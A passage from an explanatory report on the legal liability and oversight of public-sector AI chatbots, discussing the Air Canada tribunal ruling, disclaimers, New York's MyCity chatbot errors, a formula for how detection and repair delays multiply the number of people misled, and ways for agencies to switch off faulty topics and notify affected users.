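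The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The reasoning did not depend on whether a language model had written the reply. The case concerned a company and its paying customer, and a small-claims ruling from British Columbia does not bind Finnish courts. It still shows that "the machine said it" can be a weak excuse where the law allows compensation for financial loss.

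### What a disclaimer changes

Most public chatbots carry a warning that their answers may be wrong. The warning leads some people to check the answers. Where liability depends on whether a person reasonably relied on a statement, a clear and specific warning can also weaken that person's claim.

A general warning does not change what the law requires of the citizen or relieve the authority of its own duties. A British taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax. In the Finnish government's view, people's growing awareness that AI can hallucinate makes no real difference to the protection of legitimate expectations, because a customer may expect correct advice from an authority whatever technology it uses. A general warning only tells people the same thing in writing, so by that reasoning it should not make much difference either.

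A general warning is also useless against some errors. The linked page gives the 200-euro limit but not the exception, so a student who follows the advice to check it won't find the mistake. A specific warning would work better, such as "This answer assumes that you receive no other benefits", because the student would then know which fact to check.

### MyCity's errors and the time it took to find them

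New York City launched a generative chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot had told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

These were not obscure exceptions, and an official who enforces housing or wage rules could have asked the same questions before launch. After launch, the city had more than five months to find the errors, but reporters with no special access found them first. Mayor Eric Adams defended keeping the chatbot online while the city improved it, and the city added a stronger warning that users should not treat its answers as legal advice. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a plan to shut it down.

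Nobody knows how many business owners acted on the wrong answers. A simple formula shows why the delay matters:

```
people misled = a · e · (t₁ + t₂)
```

Here a is the number of questions per day that involve the faulty point, e the share of them that get the wrong answer, t₁ the number of days the agency takes to notice the fault, and t₂ the number of days it then takes to fix it. If 40 people a day ask about a rule and a quarter get the wrong answer, a fault that takes 165 days to notice and 10 to fix misleads 1,750 people. If the agency notices the fault in 14 days and fixes it in one, the fault misleads 150.

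The agency can't know e for a fault it hasn't found. It has much more control over the two delays, so it can make meaningful promises about them. It can promise to read a sample of conversations every week, answer every complaint about the chatbot within two days, and rerun its test questions on a topic whenever the law on that topic changes. Rerunning the questions would help with errors that begin on a known date, such as an outdated deadline.

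### Correcting a fault and its consequences

Fixing a generative chatbot can take longer than finding the fault, because staff have to work out whether a page, the search or the system prompt caused it, and a change to any of these can make other answers worse. For each subject, the agency can prepare a switch that replaces generated answers with a checked text or a referral to the telephone service during the repair. t₂ can then be an hour even if the repair takes three weeks.

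The same switch lets an agency decide topic by topic how much to guarantee. It could use checked texts for reporting duties, repayment and appeals, where people lose money or rights if an answer is wrong, and let the model write about forms and opening hours. The router would sometimes misclassify a question, so the model would still answer a few questions about appeals.

Repairing the chatbot does not help the 150 people it has already misled. The Finnish bill requires an authority to correct the fault in the advice, but does not specifically require the authority to contact the people who received it. An agency can contact them only if it has kept the conversations and knows who the users were. Kamu, for example, required no login, so its users were anonymous unless they identified themselves.

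A chatbot could offer to send a correction if an answer later proves wrong, and ask for an e-mail address only for that purpose. The agency would then have to store and protect personal data, and many people would decline. But the student who accepted could learn of the mistake after two weeks rather than when the demand for repayment arrives, and could report the job before much of the debt had built up.
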